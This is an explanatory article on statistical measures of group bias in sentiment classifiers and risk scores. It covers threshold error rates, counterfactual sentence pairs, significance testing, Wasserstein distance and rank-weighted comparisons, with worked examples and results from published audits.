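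The researchers then tested both models on template sentences, such as "I liked that ___ writer", filling the blank with words for different groups. The templates covered seven attributes: gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. Each attribute had 20 positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative templates. The models treated groups differently for most of the attributes, with the largest differences for disability and the smallest for nationality.

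Metrics based on probabilities picked up differences that metrics based on predicted classes missed. This happened with terms that describe people by the sex they were assigned at birth in the two-class model, and with typically female and male names in the three-class model. A significance test on the probabilities found a difference between the names in the three-class model (p ≈ 0.000003) but no evidence of one in the two-class model (p = 0.87). An auditor who tested only the two-class model would have had no reason to suspect a problem with names. Because the researchers trained the two models separately, the experiment can't show that merging the classes caused this contrast.

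The choice of error rate mattered even among metrics based on predicted classes. For sentences that mention cis people (whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth), the two-class model had a clearly unusual false negative rate but an ordinary false positive rate. Comparing only false positive rates would not have shown that the model was misjudging positive sentences about them.

Czarnowska and colleagues also warn against dividing one error rate by another to compare them, because a small difference between two low rates can look large as a ratio. New York's impact ratio has the same problem. If 4 in 1,000 people from one group pass a very high threshold and 2 in 1,000 from another do, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. Pass rates of 98% and 96% give a ratio of 0.98, but the failure rates, 2% and 4%, give 0.5.

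Both classifiers used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the biases they showed are poor evidence about the systems that companies use in 2026. But the effect of the threshold follows from arithmetic and applies to any model that outputs the most probable class. Czarnowska and colleagues generally recommend using at least one metric of each kind, possibly with a significance test.

A difference in probabilities needs careful reading too, because it may reflect only how certain the model is. If users see only the predicted class, a change from 0.95 to 0.60 does not affect them.

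### When a threshold is the right choice

Many systems act on a sentiment score only when it crosses a threshold. A forum might hide comments that score below 0.2, or a support desk might escalate messages that score below 0.3. The error rate at that threshold is then the right measure to compare across groups, because it shows how often the system takes the wrong action for each one. Although Filippi and colleagues criticize the median, they agree that auditors who know the threshold should treat the problem as two-class classification.

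Suppose a shop publishes every review with a score above 0.50, and human readers decide that none of the eight texts is positive enough to publish. The shop wrongly publishes one of group A's four reviews and two of group B's. The false positive rates at a threshold of 0.40 are irrelevant, since the shop rejects a review that scores 0.42 just as it rejects one that scores 0.10. An average over all thresholds would be the wrong measure here because it would include thresholds the shop never uses.

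A known action also makes it easier to define the truth. Instead of asking annotators how positive a message is and then choosing a cut-off, an auditor can ask them directly whether the message needs an urgent reply. The answer is yes or no, so the share of urgent messages that the system fails to escalate is a well-defined false negative rate. (Here the "positive" class is "urgent", even though urgent messages have low sentiment scores.)

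Which error rate matters more depends on the harm each error does. At the support desk, a false negative leaves a customer with an urgent problem waiting, while a false positive mostly takes up staff time. For sentiment classifiers in general, Czarnowska and colleagues suggest that classifying a positive sentence about a group as negative can do more harm than the opposite mistake, because it can reinforce negative stereotypes.

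Some systems use more than one threshold. If a company sorts messages into negative, neutral and positive with thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75, and each class leads to a different action, an auditor needs to compare the groups at both thresholds.

In other systems the threshold changes with the scores that come in. A support desk that can give 50 messages priority each day will take the 50 with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are. The auditor should therefore check which messages got priority on real days instead of applying a fixed threshold. By the same logic, New York's median is the right threshold for an employer who advances exactly half of all candidates.

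An audit at one cut-off also becomes outdated if the operator changes the cut-off. In the eight-text example, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 doubles group A's false positive rate and leaves group B's unchanged. An operator who expects to adjust the cut-off should therefore have the auditor test the whole range of likely values.

Often there is no threshold to test. A company that sells sentiment scores to hundreds of clients may not know how any of them uses the scores. A pollster who averages the scores of thousands of posts doesn't sort the posts into classes, and any change in a score, however small, affects the average.

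## How are differences in mean score used to measure bias?

A pollster, or anyone else who averages thousands of sentiment scores, will want to know whether the averages differ between groups. The score gap is one group's mean score minus the other's. In the eight-text example, the gap is 0.43 − 0.37 = 0.06 in group A's favour. The gap uses every score, requires no threshold, and is in the same units as the scores.

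On ordinary texts, comparing mean scores tests only the weak form of independence, and a gap may reflect a real difference in what the groups wrote. The eight-text example rules this out because both groups have the same true scores. Without true scores, researchers need another way to hold the content of the texts fixed.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

Counterfactual pairs do this. For n pairs, the paired score gap is

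(1/n) × Σ (sᵢA − sᵢB),

where sᵢA is the system's score for the i-th sentence with group A's word in it, and sᵢB is the score with group B's word.

Researchers don't need to know the true score to compare the system's errors on two sentences, because it cancels out. If both sentences in a pair have the true score y and the system scores them sA and sB, its errors are sA − y and sB − y, and the difference between the errors is sA − sB. This difference measures how much more the system overrates one group's sentences than the other's. It doesn't show which sentence the system got wrong, or whether it got both wrong. A difference of zero also doesn't mean the system is accurate, since a system that scores every sentence 0.50 would have a difference of zero.

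Suppose the four rows of the eight-text example are counterfactual pairs. The differences are 0.20, 0.22, −0.08 and −0.10, and their mean is 0.06, the same as before. Pairing never changes the mean difference, but it usually makes the estimate more precise because subtracting within pairs removes variation due to topic. A sentence about a funeral scores low and one about a wedding scores high, whoever they mention. Here the standard error of the gap falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

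The method assumes that the group word has no effect on the true score. As a counterexample, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) note in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls such pairs asymmetric. In its example, from toxic comment detection, replacing "black power" with "white power" can make a harmless comment toxic, and it says similar cases are likely in sentiment analysis. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that averages over a varied set of sentences still reveal systematic bias. That seems reasonable for ordinary first names, but less so for the names of famous people.

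### One set of sentences, 219 submissions

The best-known study of score gaps between paired sentences is Kiritchenko and Mohammad's, which used their Equity Evaluation Corpus of 8,640 sentences. They built the sentences from eleven templates. Seven, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", contain an emotion word, and four, such as "I saw ___ in the market", do not. They filled the blank with one of 60 names or phrases: 20 first names common among African Americans, 20 common among European Americans, and ten matched pairs of phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter". They used each emotional template with 20 emotion words in turn, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness.

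Fifty teams in the SemEval-2018 competition ran their systems on these sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. The teams made 219 submissions, each predicting either sentiment (called valence in the competition) or the intensity of one of the four emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The templates and emotion words form 144 combinations, counting each of the four neutral templates once. For gender, each combination gives eleven comparisons, for a total of 1,584 per submission. Ten are between matched phrases, and one is between the average scores for female and male first names. For race, each combination gives one comparison, between the average scores for African American and European American names, for a total of 144 per submission.

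Kiritchenko and Mohammad applied a paired t-test to each set of comparisons. The test divides the mean difference by its standard error and calculates how often a ratio at least that large would arise by chance if the true mean difference were zero. With 219 submissions and two tests each, some submissions would look biased by chance. The researchers therefore counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

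The table gives the results for the 36 submissions that predicted sentiment. The last two columns show the average difference, calculated separately for comparisons where the first group scored higher and those where it scored lower.

| Comparison | Test result | Submissions | Average when higher | Average when lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | No significant gap | 5 | 0.020 | −0.018 |
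| Women minus men | Women higher | 22 | 0.023 | −0.013 |
| Women minus men | Men higher | 9 | 0.012 | −0.014 |
| African American minus European American names | No significant gap | 3 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| African American minus European American names | African American higher | 4 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| African American minus European American names | European American higher | 29 | 0.003 | −0.011 |

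Most systems rated sentences about women as more positive than matching sentences about men, and sentences with European American names as more positive than those with African American names. The emotion predictions followed the same racial pattern. Of the 46 submissions that predicted sadness, 35 gave significantly higher scores to sentences with African American names.

Across all five tasks, the average differences for submissions with a significant gap were small, at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. Even these averages overstate the gap, because each leaves out the comparisons that went the other way. The mean over all comparisons must lie between the values in the two columns. But the largest difference on a single comparison was 0.34, and it came from changing one word.

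Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that racial bias was more widespread than gender bias, but the gender differences in their table were mostly larger. Each race comparison averages 20 names on each side, which reduces the effect of individual names and makes a small gap easier to detect.

### Opposite differences cancel

A mean gap near zero can hide large differences on individual pairs. On the anger task, 12 submissions had no significant gender gap. When they scored the woman's sentence higher, the difference averaged 0.042, and when they scored it lower, it averaged −0.043. For the 21 submissions that gave significantly higher anger scores to women, the averages were 0.019 and −0.014. So the submissions with no significant gap changed their scores more than twice as much when the gender changed.

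These submissions passed because their differences went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. Large differences like these also increase the standard error, which makes any remaining gap harder to detect. The same pattern appeared for fear, joy and sadness. It didn't appear for race in the sentiment task, where the three submissions that passed had very small differences. Most submissions without a significant gap also predicted the sentiment or emotion of real tweets poorly, so passing the test was little evidence of quality.

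Whether cancellation matters depends on how people use the scores. When a pollster averages them, the differences cancel in that average too, at least if the sentences in the poll resemble those in the test. But a customer's complaint can still wait longer because the system happened to score "my daughter" higher than "my son" in that sentence.

### Few large changes or many small ones

*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) extended the corpus by working with native speakers to write similar sentences in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) used these sentences to test models that learn sentiment from English reviews and then rate texts in another language. In both studies, the models gave ratings from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Both reported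 the variance of the differences within pairs as well as the mean. They subtracted the rating for the minority or female version from the rating for the other version, so a positive mean indicates bias against the minority or against women.

Both studies marked a gap of 3% of the scale for reference, following Kiritchenko and Mohammad. On a scale from 1 to 5, which spans four points, that is 0.12 points. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues explain that, for every hundred reviews mentioning a minority group, the system could take one point off twelve of them or change three of them from 5 to 1.

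| | Twelve reviews lose one point | Three reviews fall from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The variance separates the two cases but doesn't show which ratings changed, so the researchers used a cross-table, with the rating for one version of the sentence in the rows and the rating for the other in the columns. If the model is unbiased, every pair is on the diagonal. A pair whose rating drops by one point is next to the diagonal, and a pair whose rating drops from 5 to 1 is in a corner.

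The cross-tables showed differences that were not visible in the means. In Chinese, a model trained on Chinese reviews and one trained on English reviews had gender gaps of similar size in opposite directions. The first model mostly changed ratings by one point, while the second often switched between very positive and very negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues prefer the first model and warn against relying on aggregate measures alone. In the four-language study, an older type of Japanese classifier often changed neutral ratings to very negative when a sentence mentioned a racial minority. A classifier built on a pre-trained language model was also biased against minorities, but it made many smaller changes.

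Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the 3% benchmark arbitrary and say that smaller gaps may still be unacceptable in some applications. The benchmark is also lenient, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 0.03 was the upper limit of averages that covered differences in only one direction.

### Signed and absolute differences

Researchers can avoid cancellation by dropping the minus signs before averaging. In the eight-text example, the signed mean is 0.06 and the mean absolute difference is 0.15. The signed mean shows which group the system favours overall, and the mean absolute difference shows how much the group word changes a score on average.

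The choice can reverse a ranking of models. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) asked models to rate about 10,000 descriptions of Japanese companies' results from 1 to 5, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. They published how often each difference occurred, which is enough to calculate both means.

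| Model | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.14 | 0.20 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the least biased of the three models by the signed mean, since naming the company raised about as many ratings as it lowered, but the most biased by the absolute mean. The absolute mean would matter more to an investor who follows a single company.

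Absolute differences also have a drawback, because random noise makes them larger. A language model may rate the same text differently on different runs. This noise averages out of a signed mean as the number of pairs grows, but it does not average out of an absolute mean. If each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, two runs on an identical sentence differ by about 1.13σ on average. Some of the 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo may therefore be noise rather than an effect of company names.

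Noise is an even bigger problem with more than two groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues inserted the names of controversial public figures into 1,000 real online comments from each of four sources. For each comment, they took the difference between the highest and lowest score that any name produced. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, this range averaged between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on the source. But adding names can widen the range and never narrow it, even if the differences between names are only noise.

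Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) quantify this effect in *AgentFairBench*. They gave language models each hiring, lending or medical case under six different names and measured the range of the six scores. With normally distributed noise and no bias, the range of six scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. In an earlier draft, they had compared the six-name range with the difference between two repeated runs and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. The fix is to compare the six-name range with the range of six runs on the same input.

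Czarnowska and colleagues found that only two of the 15 metrics they tested keep the sign of the difference, and they advise using at least one metric that does. It seems wise to report both the signed and the absolute mean difference, with a measure of noise alongside the absolute one.

### Significance and size

A significance test checks whether chance could explain a gap, not how large the gap is. With enough pairs, even a trivial gap becomes significant. Suppose a system's pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. Under Kiritchenko and Mohammad's strict cut-off, a gap of about 0.004 would be significant with 1,584 independent pairs. With 44 pairs, the gap would have to be about 0.026.

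Their results illustrate this. When they repeated the gender test on only the 44 comparisons without emotion words, the number of sentiment submissions with a significant gap fell from 31 to 5. The systems hadn't become fairer, and the differences on these neutral sentences were in fact slightly larger on average. The test simply had less data. (The 1,584 comparisons also contain less information than their number suggests, because they reuse the same eleven templates and ten pairs of phrases.)

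*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) shows the effect at the other extreme, with 1.9 billion data points. It reports that newer Qwen models are slightly more biased than older ones, with p < 0.01. But the effect size, Cohen's d, is 0.054, so the two averages differ by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The paper's comparison between Western countries and the Global South also has p < 0.01, but its d is 1.94, so the p-values don't show how much larger this second difference is.

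The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant gap as proof of fairness. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul et al., 2026) points out that showing parity requires an equivalence test, with a margin chosen in advance. For example, an auditor might decide that gaps within 0.02 of zero are negligible, and declare the groups equal only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. In the eight-text example, the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.26, so four pairs are too few to show either bias or its absence.

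A randomisation test gives a p-value for the same four pairs without assuming normally distributed differences. If the group word had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 16 possible combinations of signs would be equally likely. In eight of them the mean is at least 0.06 away from zero, so the p-value is 0.5.

Morla and colleagues used a version of this test for six names, and its results sometimes conflicted with the size of the range. For two combinations of model and task, the range was wider than noise would explain, but no name group scored consistently higher or lower. For four hiring combinations, the test found small, consistent differences even though the range was no wider than noise would explain, with names typical of white men scoring lowest.

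An audit of pain-management advice, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), recommends reporting the smallest effect the study could have detected, along with the model's ordinary variation between runs. It also recommends using several names per group and the same random seed for both versions of a case. This advice also applies to sentiment scores. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) tested small language models on sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus with random sampling switched on. For the word "displeasing", one model's average anger score was 67 for men and 43 for women, but for "irritating" it was 48 for men and 50 for women. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether the first gap reflects bias or random variation.

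### Differences and ratios

A ratio of mean scores depends on where the scale puts zero, as the example from New York's draft rule showed. On a scale with both negative and positive scores, the ratio can be meaningless. If one group's mean is 0.03 and another's is −0.01 on VADER's scale from −1 to +1, the ratio is −3, which doesn't describe how much more positive the first group's texts are. If the second mean rises to 0.001, the ratio becomes 30, although the groups' means are closer together.

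A difference in means doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on the length of the scale, so comparisons between studies should use the difference as a share of the full range. *Automated Ableism* (2023) found that adding disability terms to sentences lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average. VADER's scale is two units long, so this is 12.5% of the range, about four times the 3% yardstick.

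### Do results from templates hold up?

All these statistics describe the test sentences, and critics doubt that a few short templates represent real language. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the seven emotional templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus in 40 ways. For instance, "The situation makes ___ feel angry" became "___ is feeling angry due to the situation". They ran the original and reworded sentences through one sentiment classifier and repeated the paired t-test for each template.

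The result changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. Nine lost a significant gap in favour of men, three gained one, and one switched to favouring women. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) tested a wider set of models and reached a similar conclusion about how much a test's construction affects its result.

This is strong evidence against drawing conclusions from a single template. It is weaker evidence against the overall finding, because 28 of the 40 rewordings still showed a significant gap in favour of men and only one favoured women. A gap whose p-value was already close to the cut-off can also lose significance after a very small change. Some rewordings changed more than the grammar. For example, one replaced a statement about how a person feels with one saying that the person "is dealing with" a certain kind of situation.

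One response is to use more wordings, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise. Another is to put names into real text, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles, having removed sentences that would become false or ungrammatical with another name. They then asked seven language models for the sentiment towards the politician, in six languages. On average, the models rated politicians of the left and centre more positively and those of the right and far right more negatively. The ratings varied less with invented names, which suggests that what the models had learned about real politicians affected the scores.

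Elbouanani and colleagues (2026) tested the criticism more directly. They had a language model write about 1,000 templates for each task and compared the results with those from existing collections of real text. The bias scores of individual politicians, companies and other names correlated at 0.74 to 0.98 across the two kinds of text. This is compatible with Seshadri and colleagues' findings, since a result can vary between templates and still be stable when averaged over hundreds of them.

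The agreement may be somewhat overstated, because the same language model that wrote the templates also rewrote real sentences that contained details such as gender or place. Elbouanani and colleagues concede that small changes of wording can still shift their scores. They also standardize the scores instead of reporting ordinary score gaps. For each sentence, they subtract the average over all names and divide by the standard deviation across names. A sentence in which names barely affect the rating therefore counts as much as one in which they change it completely. North Korea's score of −1.26 means that models rated it well below most other countries, but it doesn't give the difference in points on a sentiment scale.

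## How can two groups' scores be compared at every threshold at once?

Equal mean scores satisfy only the weak form of independence. The full criterion requires both groups to have the same share of texts above every possible threshold t:

P(R > t | group A) = P(R > t | group B) for every t from 0 to 1.

If this holds, no choice of threshold can favour either group. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) measure how far a system falls short of it in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* by averaging the gap between the two shares over all thresholds.

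### The gap at each threshold

In the eight-text example, the gap changes only where the threshold passes one of the eight scores, so nine ranges of thresholds cover the whole scale.

| Threshold between | Group A share above | Group B share above | Gap (A minus B) | Width of range | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.10 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 4/4 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 0.10 | +0.025 |
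| 0.20 and 0.30 | 4/4 | 2/4 | +2/4 | 0.10 | +0.050 |
| 0.30 and 0.42 | 3/4 | 2/4 | +1/4 | 0.12 | +0.030 |
| 0.42 and 0.48 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 1/4 | 2/4 | −1/4 | 0.04 | −0.010 |
| 0.52 and 0.56 | 0/4 | 2/4 | −2/4 | 0.04 | −0.020 |
| 0.56 and 0.62 | 0/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0.06 | −0.015 |
| 0.62 and 1 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

Thresholds between 0.10 and 0.42 favour group A and those between 0.48 and 0.62 favour group B, so moving a single threshold could reverse the comparison. The widths add up to 1, so the sum of the last column is the average gap, which is 0.06 if the signs are kept and 0.15 if they are ignored.

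### Why the average gap is a distance

The first total, 0.06, is the score gap. A text with a score of 0.30 is above every threshold below 0.30, which is 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. So a text's score is the share of thresholds it exceeds, and a group's mean score is the share of its texts above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives the average signed gap between those shares.

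The second total, 0.15, is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. This takes a few more steps to show:

1. Sort each group's scores from lowest to highest and pair them off: 0.30 with 0.10, 0.42 with 0.20, 0.48 with 0.56, and 0.52 with 0.62.
2. Pick a threshold, such as 0.35. Three of group A's scores lie above it and two of group B's. Because both lists are in order, exactly one pair is split, with one score above the threshold and the other below. At any threshold, the number of split pairs equals the difference between the two counts, so the share of split pairs is the size of the gap.
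3. A threshold splits a pair only if it falls between the pair's two scores. The pair 0.30 and 0.10 is therefore split by 20% of thresholds, the same as the difference between its scores.
4. The average gap over all thresholds is therefore the average difference within the sorted pairs, (0.20 + 0.22 + 0.08 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.15.
5. No other way of pairing the scores gives a smaller average, because every pairing must split at least as many pairs at each threshold as the two counts differ by. So 0.15 is the least that the scores have to move.

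In symbols, with a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ as the sorted scores,

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |P(R > t | group A) − P(R > t | group B)| dt = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Jiang and colleagues prove the identity for continuous distributions with a geometric argument. Each group has a curve showing the share of its texts that score at or below each value. Vertical slices of the area between the two curves measure the gap at each threshold, and horizontal slices measure the distance between scores at the same percentile in each group. Both sets of slices add up to the same area. The horizontal comparison also works for groups of different sizes, since it compares their medians or tenth percentiles, for example.

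The distance also measures how many decisions a correction would change. If a company moved group A's scores to match group B's and then picked a threshold at random, 15% of group A's texts would change class on average. Jiang and colleagues use this result to choose a correction that equalises the groups while changing as few decisions as possible.

### The score gap is a lower bound

Opposite gaps at different thresholds can cancel in the score gap but not in the distance, so the score gap is never larger than the distance. The two are equal only if the same group is favoured at every threshold where the groups differ. An auditor who finds a score gap of 0.06 and a distance of 0.15 therefore knows, without checking individual thresholds, that the direction of the bias reverses somewhere on the scale.

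*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2024) recommends reporting separately how much of the distance comes from thresholds that favour each group. In the eight-text example, thresholds that favour group A contribute 0.105 (70%) and those that favour group B contribute 0.045 (30%).

Closing the score gap can leave the distance unchanged. Suppose the developer adds 0.06 to each of group B's scores, making them 0.16, 0.26, 0.62 and 0.68. Both groups' means are now 0.43. The differences between the two groups' sorted scores are 0.14, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16, so the distance is still 0.15.

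Something similar happened when Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, trained neural networks to predict from American survey data whether people had a job. They trained one network normally and another with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's mean scores. (The table gives averages over ten runs, with gaps in percentage points.)

| Training | Gap in mean scores | Gap averaged over thresholds | Accuracy |
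|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.73 | 7.12 | 81.8% |
| Penalty on the gap in means | 0.39 | 3.30 | 81.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.82 | 0.97 | 77.7% |

The penalty removed 94% of the disparity by the first measure but only 54% by the second. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict each person's gender from the score, and the first network learns to prevent this. Adversarial training reduced both gaps, but accuracy fell by about four points. A developer who checked only the means would have chosen the penalty and believed that it had almost no drawbacks.

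Correcting scores at one threshold can increase the average gap between groups across all thresholds. Jiang and colleagues tested such a correction on a model that predicted which customers in a bank's marketing campaign would open a term deposit. The correction shifted the scores of each of five age groups by a constant so that similar shares of every group passed 0.5. At that threshold, the total gap between the groups and the whole sample fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the average gap over all thresholds, summed over pairs of age groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.057. Matching the groups' whole score distributions instead reduced this sum to 0.062, and the share of wrong predictions at 0.5 rose only from 9.4% to 10.0%.

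### What the distance leaves out

A uniform average includes thresholds that nobody would use. In the eight-text example, more than half of the thresholds have no gap, most of them above 0.62, where there are no scores. If an operator expects to set the threshold between 0.40 and 0.55, the auditor can average over that range alone, which gives 0.20 instead of 0.15.

Like the score gap, the distance depends on the length of the scale, so Becker and colleagues divide by that length.

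The distance also does not show which text got which score. Suppose a system gives "my son" 0.3 and "my daughter" 0.5 in one sentence, and the reverse in another. Both groups then have the scores 0.3 and 0.5, so the distance between them is zero, even though the group word changed each score by 0.2. For counterfactual pairs, the mean absolute difference is the more sensitive measure. The two measures are equal in the eight-text example only because the table happens to list both groups' scores in ascending order.

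Like the mean absolute difference, the distance is inflated by chance, because it can't be negative. There are 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups of four. The distance averages about 0.14 over these divisions, and in 26 of them it is at least as large as the observed 0.15. So the observed distance is close to the average for random labels, and the p-value is 26/70, or 0.37. Becker and colleagues use this kind of test, with 1,000 random shufflings, for all their results.

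*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies the distance to sentiment scores because the threshold may be unknown or left to the user.

### False positive rates without a threshold

When human readers have labeled every text as positive or negative, the same calculation can compare error rates. The false positive rate at threshold t is the share of truly negative texts that score above t. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' scores on truly negative texts is therefore the gap in their false positive rates, averaged over all thresholds. For truly positive texts, the distance is the average gap in true positive rates, which equals the average gap in false negative rates. Becker and colleagues prove both results. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Dai and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Measures*, had already extended the average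 over thresholds to these rates under the name "distributional parity".

Suppose readers label the two texts with the lowest true scores in each group as negative and the other two as positive.

| Label | Group A scores | Group B scores | Distance | What it means for group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.21 | False positive rate 21 points higher on average |
| Positive | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.56, 0.62 | 0.09 | False negative rate 9 points higher on average |

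Group A does worse on both kinds of error. The overall score gap doesn't show this because group A's negative texts score higher than group B's and its positive texts score lower, and these differences offset each other. Yet at a threshold of 0.45, as shown earlier, the system makes no errors for either group.

An older and simpler criterion compares only the groups' average scores within each true class. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define "balance for the negative class" as equal average scores for the truly negative members of each group, and balance for the positive class in the same way. They describe these as generalisations of equal false positive and false negative rates. For example, if a system outputs only 0 or 1, its average score on truly negative texts is its false positive rate.

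For continuous scores, the difference in class means is a lower bound on the class distance, just as the score gap is on the overall distance. In the table above, the difference in class means equals the class distance because, within each class, the gaps between the groups all go in the same direction. But if readers had labeled all eight texts as negative, the difference in means would be 0.06 and the average gap in false positive rates would be 0.15. A system can even satisfy balance exactly while its false positive rates differ between groups at most of the thresholds that matter, as would happen with the shifted scores for group B.

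Balance is enough for someone who only reports average scores, but someone who sorts or filters texts needs the distance.

Reducing the overall distance does not reliably reduce the class distances. If a larger share of one group's texts is positive, a system that places equal shares of both groups' texts above a threshold will generally have unequal true positive or false positive rates there. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues therefore move the groups' distributions only partway together. Their method replaces each score with a weighted average of the original and the fully equalised score, and searches for the weight that makes the chosen error rates most similar between the groups across thresholds.

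### Weighting thresholds by the number of texts

Another weakness of the uniform average is that an operator can change it without changing how the texts rank. Suppose a company squares every score in the eight-text example. The texts stay in the same order, and the company can still make all the same decisions by squaring its thresholds too. But the distance falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the score gap from 0.06 to 0.005. Becker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could hide bias this way, by stretching the parts of the scale with little disparity and shrinking the parts with a lot.

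Their alternative is to weight thresholds by how many texts score near them. The auditor picks a text at random and uses its score as the threshold, rather than picking a threshold uniformly from the scale. In the example, the eight possible thresholds give gaps of 1/4, 2/4, 1/4, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 and 0, which average 0.25.

Ranks give the same result. From lowest to highest, group B's texts have ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8, and group A's have ranks 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each of the four sorted pairs is two ranks apart, and two ranks out of eight is 0.25. The measure therefore stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. For example, squaring the scores doesn't change the ranks, so the share of each group above a given text stays the same. This makes the measure useful for two-class sentiment models, whose scores a developer can express either as probabilities or as log-odds, the unbounded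 numbers from which the model computes the probabilities. Both forms rank the texts identically but give different uniform distances.

Ranks ignore how far apart the scores are. If all eight scores lay between 0.500 and 0.507 in the same order, the rank-weighted distance would still be 0.25, even though the scores would be nearly identical. The difference would matter to a support desk that answers messages in order of score, but a pollster who averages scores could ignore it.

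Small score differences can matter a lot when ranking job candidates. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same 572 CVs from 0 to 100 seven times. A CV's score typically varied by only 1.4 points between runs (one standard deviation), but its rank varied by about two places in pools of 41 to 65 candidates. On average, 18% of the candidates on the usual five-person shortlist lost their places in a given run. These changes are noise, since the CVs were identical, but a group difference of the same size would have similar consequences.

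The choice of weighting can change which error shows the larger gap between groups. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. With uniform weights, the gap between men and women was 0.161 among people who earned that much and 0.118 among those who did not. With rank weights, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.164. Most people in the data had low scores, so rank weighting gives more weight to low thresholds.

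Han and colleagues offer another measure that doesn't change when scores are rescaled, the area between the two groups' density curves. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap, but it doesn't measure how far apart the distributions are. Groups whose scores cluster tightly around 0.50 and 0.52 could get the same maximum value as groups at 0.10 and 0.90. Estimating the densities also requires smoothing, and the estimates improve more slowly with extra data than estimates of the Wasserstein-1 distance.

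### An example from criminal justice

Becker and colleagues applied their rank-weighted measures to COMPAS, a ten-point score that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica had investigated the score and accused it of bias against Black defendants. The researchers reversed the scale so that a high score means low risk, and compared Black with white defendants.

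| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share above the threshold, among people who did not reoffend | 0.161 | < 0.01 |
| Share above the threshold, among people who reoffended | 0.154 | < 0.01 |
| Calibration | 0.034 | 0.30 |
| Separate ROC curves for each group | 0.016 | 0.31 |

The first row means that, with a randomly chosen defendant's score as the threshold, Black defendants who did not reoffend were on average 16 percentage points less likely to count as low-risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. In the first two rows, the direction of the difference did not reverse at any threshold. Calibration, or whether a score means the same thing in each group, did not differ significantly.

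The last row is puzzling. A ROC curve plots a system's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Many auditors compare groups by drawing a curve for each, and here the curves are nearly identical.

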